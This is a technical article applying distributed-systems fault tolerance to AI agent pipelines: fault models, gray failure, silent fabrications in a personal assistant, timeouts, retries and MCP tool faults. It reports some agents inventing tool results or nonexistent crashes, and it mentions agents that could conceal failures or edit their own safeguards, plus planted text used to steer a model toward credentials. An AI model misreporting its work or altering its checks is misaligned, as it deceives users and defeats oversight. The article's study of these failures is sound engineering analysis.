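# Fault-Tolerance Engineering from Distributed Systems Applied to AI Agents

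## Faults, failures and how an AI agent pipeline is built

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep delivering correct service while some of its parts fail. It matters most in distributed systems, where programs on separate machines cooperate by sending messages over a network. Machines crash and networks lose messages, so the engineers who build these systems treat failure as normal. Over several decades they have settled on a set of patterns: retrying failed calls, making actions safe to repeat, ceasing to call a component that keeps failing, running several copies and comparing their outputs, and deciding in advance how much failure to accept.

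Software teams now put language models inside distributed systems. An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly reads text, calls software tools, and uses the results to choose its next step. It can move money, send email and change records through its tools. An agent is subject to every problem of the network it works across, and its model can also return output that is fluent, correctly formatted and wrong, with no error message. Researchers have begun to test the established fault-tolerance patterns one by one, but how well they work with language models is still an open question.

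### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech treats as synonyms. They mostly take their definitions from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which came out of an effort begun in 1980 to establish common terminology. A failure is the event in which a system stops delivering correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

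A bug in a rarely used line of code is a fault that lies dormant until some input makes the program run that line. The program then computes a wrong number, which is an error, and if the number reaches the user, the system has failed. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the wrong value or never uses it. One component's failure can also be another's fault. When a database returns a wrong record, the database has failed, and that failure is an external fault for the program that relies on it.

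Failures can affect the content or timing of a reply, and they can occur with or without a warning. Fail-stop failures are among the easiest to handle because the component halts and others can tell that it has halted. Silent semantic failures are among the hardest because the reply arrives on time and in the right format but is wrong in meaning.

Fault tolerance tries to stop errors from becoming failures. The techniques that Avižienis and colleagues catalogue come down to four jobs:

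- Detection finds the error.
- Containment keeps the error from spreading to other components.
- Masking uses redundancy to deliver correct service in spite of the error, as when three computers calculate the same value and the system passes on the majority's answer.
- Recovery brings the system back to a state without the error, either by returning to a saved state or by moving forward to a new one.

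A system that only masks faults hides each broken copy, so it can run out of working copies before anyone notices. Practical designs therefore usually combine masking with detection.

### The parts of an agent pipeline

For example, an agent might handle billing for a small company. When a customer owes $30, the agent has to charge the customer's card, email a receipt and open a ticket that records the payment.

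The request goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same loop works for billing. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools with the arguments each one takes, and the user's message. It sends the prompt over the network to the model provider, where the model generates its output piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution. This is called sampling, and it means the same prompt can produce different outputs.

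The model's output is either a message to the user or a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. The harness executes any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message instead of another call, so the signal that the work is finished is also sampled text.

The prompt grows with every step, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When the history gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far. Any detail left out of that list, such as the confirmation number of a charge, is no longer in the prompt.

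Designers can keep these parts together or separate them. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a move from the first design to the second. Originally, a single container, an isolated software environment, held the harness, the session log and the sandbox where the model's code ran. If the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers couldn't tell a harness bug from a lost packet or a dead container by looking at the event stream. After the separation, the model receives a container failure as an ordinary tool error, and a new harness can resume from the log when an old one crashes. Separating the parts lets them fail independently but adds boundaries between them.

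Tools may run on the same machine as the harness or on a remote server. Cloudflare's *The next generation of MCP* (2026) describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as the universal standard for connecting agents to outside services. Earlier versions needed a lasting connection between the agent and the tool server, a design that came from tools on the user's own computer. In the July 2026 version, a remote tool server can run behind a plain load balancer, which spreads requests over several machines (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Two successive calls from one agent may therefore reach different machines. The tool server usually passes the actual work to another system, such as a card processor.

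The last parts are memory and, in some pipelines, other agents. In the talk *AI Agents Are Just Distributed Systems Now*, Munaf (2026), a site reliability engineer at TikTok, proposes treating memory like a cache, a stored copy that can go out of date. For example, an agent that remembers a refund policy will base its next refund on it even after the company has changed the policy.

| Part | Role in the billing task | Network boundary | Where sampling enters |
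|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses each tool call and writes its arguments | Between harness and model provider | Every output |
| Harness | Builds prompts, executes calls, handles errors | On its links to the other parts | Only where it has a model shorten the history |
| Tool servers | Turn a call into a request to a service | Between harness and server, if the server is remote | Normally nowhere |
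| Outside services | Charge the card, send the email, store the ticket | Between tool server and service | Normally nowhere |
| Memory and session log | Hold past events, notes and policies | Between harness and storage, if storage is remote | In notes and summaries that a model wrote |
| Other agents | Take over parts of the task | Between agents, if they run on separate machines | Every message they write |

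With remote tools and one call per step, even this small task takes four requests to the model, three to tool servers and three to outside services. A request or reply can get lost in any of these ten exchanges, and any of the four model outputs can have wrong content.

### A timed-out charge and a wrong amount

Suppose the agent sends the $30 charge and no reply comes before the time limit. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, gives three possible explanations: the payment service never executed the charge, it executed the charge but the reply was lost, or the request is still on its way and could take effect a minute later. When the timeout occurs, the agent can't tell these cases apart. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) describes the general problem as a gap between what happened at the target and what the agent knows.

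If the reply got lost, that loss is the fault. The error is the agent's record that the charge was not made. The customer suffers a failure only if the agent acts on that record and charges the card again. Two established remedies are a way to look up the earlier request and an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a repeat. The timeout also helps by showing that something needs checking, although it does not reveal what happened.

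Now suppose the network works perfectly and the model writes a charge for $300. The customer is correct, and the amount is a valid number in the right field. The payment service executes the request and reports success. The receipt and the ticket also show $300, so a clerk who compares them with the charge will find that all three records agree.

The error, the number in the tool call, is easy to locate, but the fault that caused it is harder to find. It may have been a typo in a support ticket, an old price in memory, or just an unlucky sample. The payment service did exactly what the request specified. *How to build reliable AI agent systems for production* (Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), 2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent relies on a ticket with a typo and changes the address on account 132 instead of account 123. The customer database reports that the update succeeded.

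Ordinary software can catch some of these cases. AAIF recommends that the model only propose an action and that a separate policy service compare the proposal with what the user approved. Munaf wants each approval to cover specific parameters, so that consent to a $30 refund does not authorise one of $300. Such a comparison works because the correct amount exists outside the model, but there may be no reference for checking the wording of the receipt email.

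### Distributed systems, or something different in kind?

Many engineers see this pipeline as a distributed system whose builders have not yet properly applied the established patterns. Munaf grants that better models make fewer mistakes but says that no model can eliminate network failures or stale data. kirancodes, a software verification researcher, makes the stronger claim that distributed-systems impossibility results on coordination apply to groups of agents however capable the agents are.

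*Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes two instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working on one project at the same time. Each wrote a database change in a file numbered 267, and the later file silently overwrote the earlier one. Database engineers call this a lost update and have had remedies for it since the 1970s. Meiklejohn, who spent a decade on such problems, considers it a coordination failure that rewording the prompt would not fix.

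Some experimental evidence also supports the comparison. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave coding tasks to teams of one to five agents and measured how much faster the larger teams finished. Amdahl's law limits the speedup from *s* workers to 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), where *p* is the share of the work that they can do in parallel. For five agents and *p* = 0.9, the limit is about 3.6. As the law predicts, teams gained most on highly parallel tasks, less on mixed ones and almost nothing on tasks whose steps depended on each other. Even on the parallel tasks, they fell short of the limit. The experiment concerns speed, so although it makes the comparison more credible, it does not show that any particular safeguard carries over to agents.

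Other researchers argue that a probabilistic component that produces language is fundamentally different from the components these patterns were designed for. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, argue that engineers can list the behaviour of conventional automation at design time, so certifying the program also certifies its behaviour. This does not hold for an agent, because its actions depend on sampling and on inputs that no test suite includes. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) adds that rerunning an agent on identical input does not reproduce its failure. A message in plain language can also reprogram the agent that receives it. An agent might also strategically conceal a failure, which a conventional program cannot do because it has no goals.

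Shah et al. (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, examined 385 real faults, sorted them into 34 types and concluded that agent failures differ fundamentally from those of traditional software. They attribute the difference to agents having to integrate a language model, keep state over many cycles and call outside tools in a changing environment. Only the language model is new to distributed systems, so the evidence for a fundamental difference is weaker than the paper's wording suggests.

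The two camps agree more than their slogans suggest. Meiklejohn is unsure how much of the field's technique will transfer, and Telukunta and colleagues borrow error budgets, which set how much failure is permitted, from the engineers who run large web services. Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026) accept both points in *LogAct*, a design from Meta. They write that even an omniscient agent would be subject to failures and delays. Yet each of the four classical recovery methods they review assumes something that agents lack, such as repeatable execution or a sequence of steps that a developer fixed in advance. *Agents as Software* (2026) combines the two views by calling agents "probabilistic microservices".

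### What the patterns assume

Much of the dispute can be settled by examining one assumption at a time. Avižienis and colleagues stress that the faults a system can tolerate depend on the faults its designers assumed. Protection fails when components fail in ways the designers didn't anticipate, or when components expected to fail independently fail together. Five assumptions underlie the patterns that engineers now apply to agents.

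1. Failures are detectable. A retry or a switch to a backup starts only after something has registered a problem. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested whether agents notice faults in their tools. For three kinds of fault that came with an error message, detection rates lay within a point of one another. For a fault that came without one, the rate was 32 points lower, and agents missed it in 41% of trials.

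2. Failures are often transient, meaning that they go away without repair. Most bugs that survive in large programs depend on rare combinations of circumstances, which is why a second attempt so often succeeds. The $300 charge is harder to classify. A fresh sample may produce the right amount, or a misleading ticket may produce $300 every time, and a single run does not reveal which.

3. Failures are roughly independent. Two identical machines protect against worn-out hardware because they seldom wear out together, but they offer no protection against a flaw in their common design. Agents that run on the same model share a great deal of design. Telukunta and colleagues point to reviews of large deployments that list this "monoculture" as a source of correlated failures.

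4. Repeating an operation repeats the same operation. When a conventional program resends a charge, it resends the same bytes. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) observes that rerunning an agent's task samples a different output and may also repeat its effects on outside systems. The second attempt could charge a different amount on top of the first.

5. The guarded component does not alter its guard. A slow database cannot lengthen the time limit that its callers impose on it, whereas an agent that can run commands may be able to edit the settings of its own safeguards. In Anthropic's single-container design, the model's code ran next to the credentials for outside services. Text planted by an attacker had only to persuade the model to read its own environment. Anthropic moved the credentials out of the sandbox's reach, and Balakrishnan and colleagues similarly separate the process that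 executes an agent's actions from the processes that vote on whether to allow them. Both designs make the assumption true by construction, but only for the safeguards that the agent cannot reach.

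## How components fail: crashes, gray failures and plausible wrong output

A fault model is a designer's assumption about how a component can misbehave. *Failure modes in distributed systems* (2013) orders the classical models as nested sets, with fail-stop failures innermost and Byzantine failures outermost. Protection against an outer set also covers everything inside it but takes more resources, so designers prefer to assume the mildest failures they can justify.

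### The classical models

Fail-stop is the mildest kind of failure. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) describes a processor that halts automatically after any internal failure, before the effects become visible outside. *Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider, 1984) adds that other processors can tell when it has halted and can still read a fixed part of its storage. A designer can trust every output of such a processor and hand its work to another one as soon as it stops. Ordinary hardware does not behave this way, but engineers can approximate it by running the same instructions on two processors and halting when the results differ.

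In an omission failure, the component sometimes does not reply, but the replies that do arrive are correct and on time. Once the longest possible round trip has passed, no reply is coming, so the caller can send a new request without having to tell old replies from new ones.

In a timing failure, the reply is correct but comes too early or, more often, too late. The answer to a first request may arrive after the caller has sent a second, so the caller has to number its requests and discard late answers.

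A component with a Byzantine failure can behave in any way, including maliciously or in collusion with other faulty components (Schneider, 1990, *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*). The designer can assume only that no more than *t* components are faulty at once. A service needs *t* + 1 copies (two for a single failure) to survive *t* fail-stop failures, because one working copy remains and every output that appears is correct. It needs 2*t* + 1 copies (three for a single failure) to survive *t* Byzantine failures, and it takes the majority's output. Both counts assume that working copies produce identical outputs from identical requests.

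A check can turn a severe failure into a milder one. An error-detecting code lets a receiver recognise and discard a message corrupted by noise on a network link, so the software above only has to handle an omission. Without such a check, a program that relies on a component with arbitrary failures will usually have arbitrary failures too. The same applies to an agent's harness whenever it cannot check what the model returns.

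### Gray failure

Many components keep running without working properly. Engineers had talked about these "gray failures" for years, but nobody had defined the term precisely until Huang and colleagues did so in a 2017 paper, based on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to the blog post *Gray failure* (2017), they define a gray failure as one where at least one application detects problems with the system while the system's own failure detector reports it as healthy. They call this mismatch differential observability.

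*Gray Failure* (Li and Huang, 2024) reports that major breakdowns in cloud systems tend to come from subtle faults rather than from fail-stop failures. In one of its examples, virtual machines had severe network problems, but the failure detector kept receiving their regular "still alive" signals through a program on the same host, which could reach them without the network. No repair began until a user complained. Slow memory leaks and random packet loss produce similar gaps between what the detector reports and what users experience. Under this model, a component can pass its health check while failing to serve its users.

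Extra components can even make matters worse. Suppose a request splits into *m* smaller ones, and each crosses one of *n* network switches, chosen at random. The chance that the request touches a particular switch is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*. With 10 switches and 50 smaller requests, this is 99.5%. A single switch that drops packets unnoticed will therefore delay nearly every request, and a larger network is more likely to contain such a switch. *Paper review. Gray Failure* (2019) objects that this is not really redundancy, because the request needs every part to succeed rather than just one. This is true, but a system built this way will still have the problem.

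### Where language-model faults fit

Language-model faults are spread across these models, and where a fault belongs often depends on what the harness checks.

Suppose the billing agent's model refuses to write a payment reminder. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that a refusal arrives with HTTP status 200, the code for success, so monitoring that counts only errors will miss it. A field in the response gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. This signal is almost as clear as a fail-stop halt, but a harness that ignores the field may record that the reminder was written.

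Malformed JSON is easier to handle. Harnesses often ask models for JSON, a text format with strict rules about brackets and quotation marks. When the model breaks those rules, the parser rejects the text, which leaves the harness with a missing answer instead of wrong content. The feature described in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* returns valid JSON in a structure the developer specifies, unless the model refuses or the output ends early, and it flags both exceptions. A valid structure can still contain a wrong value, so the mistaken $300 charge would pass.

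An invented tool result passes such a check even though its content is wrong. For example, the model might write that the card processor confirmed a charge when the harness never made the call. Ordinary code can catch this by comparing the model's output with the harness's log, if someone has written that comparison. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes related behaviour in deployed agents under impossible constraints. The agents reported external problems and even system crashes that had not happened, and giving them accurate information during the session did not correct this.

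When a model misreads a task but correctly answers the question it thought it was asked, even the log looks right. For example, an agent might be asked what a customer owed on 30 June, but look up today's balance and report it accurately. Schneider calls a component faulty once its behaviour no longer matches its specification. Here the specification is what the user meant, which the system doesn't record anywhere.

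A quality drop after a model update looks most like gray failure. Suppose a new version reads scanned invoices slightly less accurately. Every call still succeeds at normal speed, and any single mistake could have come from the old version. Only the error rate over many invoices would reveal the change.

Most of these faults are not fail-stop, because nothing forces an AI model to halt when it is wrong. It can express doubt or decline to answer, but it can also continue to a fluent conclusion that its input does not support. The Byzantine fault model covers such output because it allows any behaviour, including that of an enemy who picks the most damaging output and coordinates several components. An AI model that misreads an invoice has no such aim. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, judged that most risks to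 organisations came from models' limited abilities rather than from deception, although they advised readers to follow the growing evidence on AI scheming. An attacker who plants instructions in an agent's input can also make its failures adversarial.

Planning for Byzantine failures does not solve the problem either, because Schneider's majority vote works only if most copies are correct, and several copies of one model may all misread the same ticket.

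Silent semantic failures are common enough to show up in tests. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 silent failures in 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks on security-focused programming tasks. It focuses mainly on code that passes its unit tests but doesn't meet security requirements. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, also found that faulty runs often finish without a clear error signal.

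### Twenty-two silent incidents in one agent system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) followed such failures in a personal assistant in daily use, which has run on one Mac since March 2026 and communicates over WhatsApp and Discord. The assistant has about 40 scheduled jobs, including an evening digest, and can use models from eight providers. At the end of the study it had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks, which test whether it still follows a set of written rules.

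Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents. Each reached the live system, included a period of failure during which every automatic indicator showed normal operation, and ended with a full written investigation. "Silent" here means that no usable warning reached a person. In older fault-tolerance terminology, a silent failure means that the component produces no output, which is almost the opposite of what happened in some of these cases.

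Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| Class | Incidents | How the error escapes notice | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment quirks | 1 | The code is correct, but the machine it runs on behaves unexpectedly | Invalid characters crashed a text tool and disabled a monitoring script for seven days |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | The code expects files or formats that the live system does not have | A component looked for a file in three wrong places and then ran without its filter for five days |
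| Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | Some layer discards the error or removes its cause | A used-up quota reached the operator as "502: Bad Gateway" |
| Fabrication | 4 | Polluted input turns into confident false output | Error messages became an industry analysis |
| Missed steps and blind diagnostics | 8 | Someone skips a deployment step, or a diagnostic tool cannot see the problem | Backups to an external drive failed for 60 days |

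The silent periods lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent saved notes in a file and happened to name it HEARTBEAT.md, a name the system reserved for control instructions. The file's contents made the model answer every message with a short acknowledgement code. Another component removed that code from outgoing messages, as designed, so the user received nothing.

The 60-day case began when macOS denied the backup job access to the drive. Wu tested and rejected six explanations, partly because macOS was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the diagnosis software recorded as normal. Wu concludes that how long a fault went unnoticed depended on how far it was from any monitoring, rather than on how complicated the code was. The faults that lasted longest were between components, where no test ran.

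A person caught about 70% of the failures by noticing a problem in the system's output, such as a digest that looked shallow or had not arrived. Wu cautions that this operator may be unusually attentive. The unit tests found almost none, partly by definition, since a fault they caught never became a silent incident.

Wu also audited the governance checks against the first 15 incidents. The checks in place beforehand could not have fully prevented any of them, but could have given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, no check had covered that kind of problem. In 13 of the 15 cases, the checks Wu added afterwards scored at least half on blocking future failures of the same kind. Wu concludes that such audits prevent repeat failures but do not predict new ones.

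The 0% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it has the same bias as the unit-test figure. If a governance check had stopped a problem in advance, there would have been no incident to audit. Wu also found that 67 of the checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time. The 87% figure is more informative, though it rests on Wu's own scoring of the new checks.

The study covers one system on one computer. The system's two operators, Wu and Anthropic's model Claude, classified the incidents without independent reviewers, and Claude also drafted the paper. The study omits failures that nobody had noticed by its end, so some may have gone undetected for more than 60 days. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about other systems. The accounts of individual incidents are stronger evidence because they trace each cause step by step, and Wu has published all 22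 investigations.

### From an error message to an industry analysis

Wu calls the fabrication class "fail-plausible". In these failures, the system turns an internal error into coherent, fitting and false output. The clearest case came from a nightly job that looks for patterns in the user's notes:

1. The job sent material from about 290 notes to a model in separate calls and saved the results for a final call to combine.
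2. A malformed character in one scraped text stopped the program halfway through writing a request. The truncated request came back with HTTP status 400, the code for a bad request.
3. A logging function wrote this error to the program's normal output instead of its separate error channel. The script that called it treated the output as data, so the cache filled with error messages.
4. The final model call received the error messages along with an instruction to find signals across different subjects. It produced an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models.
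5. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

There was no such crisis. Every step after the bad character did roughly what its programmer intended, and every test kept passing. The most important of Wu's several repairs was a small change that sent log messages to the error channel, where the script would not read them as data.

In another case, a system alert ended up in the chat history. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model claimed to have received a follow-up task and told the user to change a security setting on the Mac. In a third case, the model read a list of relevant research papers, inferred that the user's project had shipped, and announced the nonexistent release in the evening digest.

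Wu considers this class specific to systems with language models, but the remaining case does not fit, because an ordinary script produced the text. When the model call in a weekly review job failed, the script filled the review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it. The result was plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

### Failures in benchmark traces

The best-known earlier classification is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. According to Wu's summary, it draws on more than 1,600 annotated traces, or step-by-step records, of multi-agent systems from seven frameworks. It has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and weak verification of results. The modes include repeating a step, ignoring another agent's input and failing to ask for clarification. Agreement between the annotators, measured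 by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Wu reports no comparable figure.

Most failures in MAST are visible in the trace, as an unfinished task or a wrong answer, so MAST can compare many systems. But a benchmark trace cannot show how long a failure would stay hidden or who would notice it. Wu's incidents looked like successes when they happened, and some became visible only weeks later. MAST's categories also suit a misread task better than the false industry analysis, which began with a logging bug outside any conversation between agents.

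MAST is also tied to one kind of design. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the agents in MAST's systems share a workspace and a central coordinator. Some of MAST's failure modes, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. Such agents have other problems that MAST leaves out, for example when one never discovers that another has an ability it needs.

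### Is this only gray failure?

For many of the 22 incidents, "fail-plausible" could fairly be called a new name for gray failure, since the health checks pass while the user suffers. Wu traces two of the classes, swallowed errors and missed steps, directly to the earlier research.

Gray failure, by definition, requires some application or user to observe that the system is unhealthy. The false industry analysis therefore becomes a gray failure only once its reader grows suspicious. Until then, neither the reader nor the failure detector detects a problem. As a remedy for gray failure, Huang and colleagues recommend combining observations from many parts of a system, but more readers of a believable text will help only if one of them checks it against something else.

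Plausible wrong output is an older problem than gray failure. A database that returns the wrong customer's record also produces plausible, well-formed and false output, and the Byzantine model has always covered it. Language models make this happen more easily. An ordinary template given the same cache would have printed "HTTP Error 400" where a headline belonged, and the reader would have seen the fault at once. The model replaced the error message with readable prose, although nobody had programmed it to do so. The script in the weekly review job did something similar, so the difference is one of degree, but it is large enough to matter in practice.

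*Paper review. Gray Failure* makes a different criticism, that gray failures come from gaps in the specification. On this view, if engineers had defined healthy behaviour properly, they would have built detectors for everything else. Specifying healthy behaviour works well for the input to Wu's digest, where a simple program can enforce the rule "no error messages in the data". It works less well for the output, because "the analysis must follow from its sources" is easy to write down but laborious to check. Wu tried to automate part of this checking with a model that reviews the previous day's messages. It caught a real fabrication, but it also reported that a message had been cut off when it had not.

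## Timeouts and retries

The simplest response to a failed call is to retry it. A harness must first decide whether the call has failed, and when no reply comes, it can base that decision only on how long it has waited.

### Turning silence into a suspected failure

A timeout is the longest a caller will wait for a reply. When it expires, the caller treats the call as failed, but this is a guess. Under the omission model, the round trip has a known maximum time, but real networks and model services have no such limit. A caller that gives up after 30 seconds may miss a correct reply that would have arrived after 31.

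A timeout that is too long can do harm. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a service with 1,000 worker threads, each handling one request at a time. The service receives 1,000 requests a second and answers each in a tenth of a second, so about 100 threads are busy. Then 5% of requests stop getting any answer. With a 100-second timeout, each of these requests holds its thread for 100 seconds, so 50 of them a second need 50 × 100 = 5,000 threads, five times as many as the service has. Healthy requests then fail because no thread is free, and the overall failure rate rises from 5% to about 80%.

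A timeout that is too short makes callers abandon and repeat calls that would have succeeded. Amazon Web Services' *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* warns that these retries can turn a small slowdown into a complete outage. AWS usually chooses an acceptable rate of false timeouts, such as 0.1%, and sets the timeout at the response time that 99.9% of calls stay under.

This method needs reasonably stable response times, which language models don't have. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) found that the slowest calls took up to 69 times as long as the fastest, even with the same question and output length. One hosted model, Llama-3.1-405B, took from 6.5 to 450 seconds.

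Load makes the problem worse. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) measured the wait for the first piece of output from vLLM, a program for running language models on servers. Under light load, the median wait was 0.52 seconds, and 95% of requests waited no more than 12.5 seconds. When the request rate slightly more than doubled, the median rose to 45.5 seconds. A 12.5-second timeout would cut off 5% of requests under light load and more than half under heavy load, when the server has no capacity for retries. Different settings lowered the heavy-load median to 13.9 seconds, still over the limit.

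For long requests, Anthropic recommends streaming the reply piece by piece. The harness can then set separate time limits for the first piece, the gaps between pieces and the whole reply, so it does not mistake a model still writing for a dead connection. Timeouts for tool calls are not much easier to set. *TraceLab* (2026) found that coding agents' tool calls vary widely in duration, even within one type of tool.

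Whole tasks vary more in duration than single calls. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), agent runs lasted from seconds to several hours. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) attributes most of the long runs to agents that keep calling the model and their tools without making progress. One exception was DeerFlow, a research agent with a strict limit on its number of searches. A cap on steps addresses this kind of failure more directly than a time limit does.

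Each service's time limit also has to fit within the time its caller has left. If the user will wait 30 seconds and the harness has used 7, the next service should get at most 23. Google calls this deadline propagation. Without it, a tool may work for 20 seconds on a request whose sender has already stopped waiting.

### Backoff, jitter and retry storms

If a service has failed because it is overloaded, an immediate retry adds to the overload. Exponential backoff makes the caller wait longer after each failure. With a first wait of *b* and a maximum of *C*, the wait before retry *n* is the smaller of *C* and *b* × 2^(*n* − 1). For *b* = 1 second and *C* = 10 seconds, the waits are 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 10 seconds.

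Backoff alone leaves callers synchronised. If a thousand agents lose their connection at the same moment, they will all retry one second later and again two seconds after that. Jitter spreads the retries out, for example by having each agent wait a random time between zero and the calculated backoff time. Anthropic's client library retries twice by default with exponential backoff, and if the server specifies a waiting time, the library uses that instead.

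AWS describes retries as "selfish" because the caller takes more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. This is harmless while failures are rare, but when many callers retry against an overloaded service, they create a retry storm. In Google's example, a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which are retried a second later along with the next 10,100. The server then receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200, and a second later it rejects 300, even though user demand has not changed. Even if demand falls to 9,000 requests a second, the retries may keep the server overloaded.

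Retries also multiply when several layers make them independently. Suppose a web page calls a server, which calls a second server, which queries a failing database, and each of the three callers makes up to four attempts. One click leads to 4 calls to the first server, 4 × 4 = 16 calls to the second and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 database queries.

An agent adds another layer of retries, because the model can repeat a call that the harness and the client library have already retried. If each of the three makes four attempts, the tool receives 64 calls. An engineer who adds up the retry settings will miss the model's retries, since they appear in no configuration file. Each of the model's attempts also requires another model call with a longer prompt.

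The main remedy is to retry at only one layer. A retry budget also helps by capping the total number of retries across all requests. Google suggests, for example, allowing each running program 60 retries a minute and returning any further failures directly to the caller. AWS uses a token bucket, in which each retry uses a token and new tokens arrive at a fixed rate. Occasional failures are retried immediately, but in a widespread failure the tokens run out and retries are limited to that rate. AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* recommends backoff, jitter and a retry budget for agents too. The harness must enforce this budget because it has to include calls that the model itself repeats.

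### What a retry assumes

Backoff and retry budgets limit the damage that retries can do. A retry helps only if the caller detects the failure, the fault is transient, repeating the action is safe, and the service has spare capacity.

Retry storms occur when a system lacks the spare capacity to handle retries. Whether a retry is safe depends on the action, since reading a customer's balance twice is harmless but charging their card twice is not. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) treats a retry after a timeout as justified only if an idempotency key prevents a second execution or there is proof that the first never happened.

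Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested the other two conditions. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tasks in which a chosen tool failed. The failure was either visible, such as an HTTP error, or silent, meaning a well-formed but wrong result. It either affected one call or lasted for the rest of the task. An agent recovered if it retried after a transient fault, found another route around a permanent one, or stopped when no other route existed. These are the average recovery rates when the prompt warned the models that tools might fail:

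| | Transient fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 81% | 38% |
| Silent | 28% | 18% |

The models did well only when an error message signaled the problem and a plain retry was the right response. How much this helps in practice depends on how many faults are transient.

### Are most faults transient?

Jim Gray, who worked on fault-tolerant computers at Tandem, made the classic argument in 1985 that most failures in mature software are transient. Design reviews, testing and years of use remove the bugs that strike every time, which he called "Bohrbugs". The remaining bugs are mostly "Heisenbugs", which seem to vanish when someone looks for them. They occur only under unusual conditions, such as full storage or two operations running in an unlucky order. Those conditions have usually passed by the time the program returns to a clean state and tries again.

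Gray's evidence came from the error logs of several dozen systems. When a process in the print-queue software failed, a backup process repeated the operation. Only one of the 132 software faults also made the backup fail. Gray admitted that better figures were needed, and his argument applies only to mature software.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, looked for the corresponding figure for agents' tools. They collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 open-source projects that offer tools over MCP and used a language model to classify each one. Most threads did not report a failure. For 13,824 of them, the model could identify both the kind of failure and how long it lasted. Of these, 91.3% were permanent, meaning every call failed until someone fixed the problem. Another 8.0% came and went in bursts, and only 0.75% were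 transient.

At face value, this nearly reverses Gray's ratio, but the two samples differ in ways that widen the gap. Someone who loses a connection once will usually just try again, and will open an issue only if the tool keeps failing. Issue trackers therefore over-represent persistent faults, as Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge, and their percentages describe reports rather than failed calls in daily use. Gray's logs also came from software that had already been cleared of most repeatable bugs, while many MCP tools are new. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), which examined 407 issues, found that the most common faults were in settings and configuration, and retrying does not fix a wrong setting.

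Iannillo and colleagues also cite a study of software from 18 space missions in which 61.4% of 520 faults were Bohrbugs, so even carefully tested software does not always fit Gray's ratio. The share of Bohrbugs among faults in agents' tools is unknown and probably differs a lot from tool to tool. A team can measure it for its own tools by logging how often a retry succeeds.

### The MCP-Injector experiment

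To test how agents handle such faults, Iannillo and colleagues built MCP-Injector, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and inserts faults in the proportions they had found. They ran 25 tasks on every combination of two models, three agent frameworks and three random seeds. They repeated this under three conditions, with a direct connection, with the injector passing everything through unchanged, and with the injector adding faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. A language model judged the results.

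Faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. More than nine in ten runs still finished, so most of the loss came from worse answers rather than crashes.

The drop is an imperfect measure of how well agents recover. A permanent fault usually began with the first call and affected every tool, so in many runs the task would have failed under any retry policy. One agent scored zero after correctly telling the user that its map search was unavailable. Another converted units from memory without calling any tool, so it encountered no fault, and it scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task.

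The agents responded to 1,302 faulty calls by switching to another tool 57% of the time, calling the same tool again 21% of the time, and otherwise giving a final answer. In 38 runs, an agent called a failing tool at least three times in a row, and the longest such chain had 12 retries. In the reasoning that the researchers examined, all from the larger model in one framework, the agents often attributed the failure to the format of the request and never distinguished a permanent fault from a transient one.

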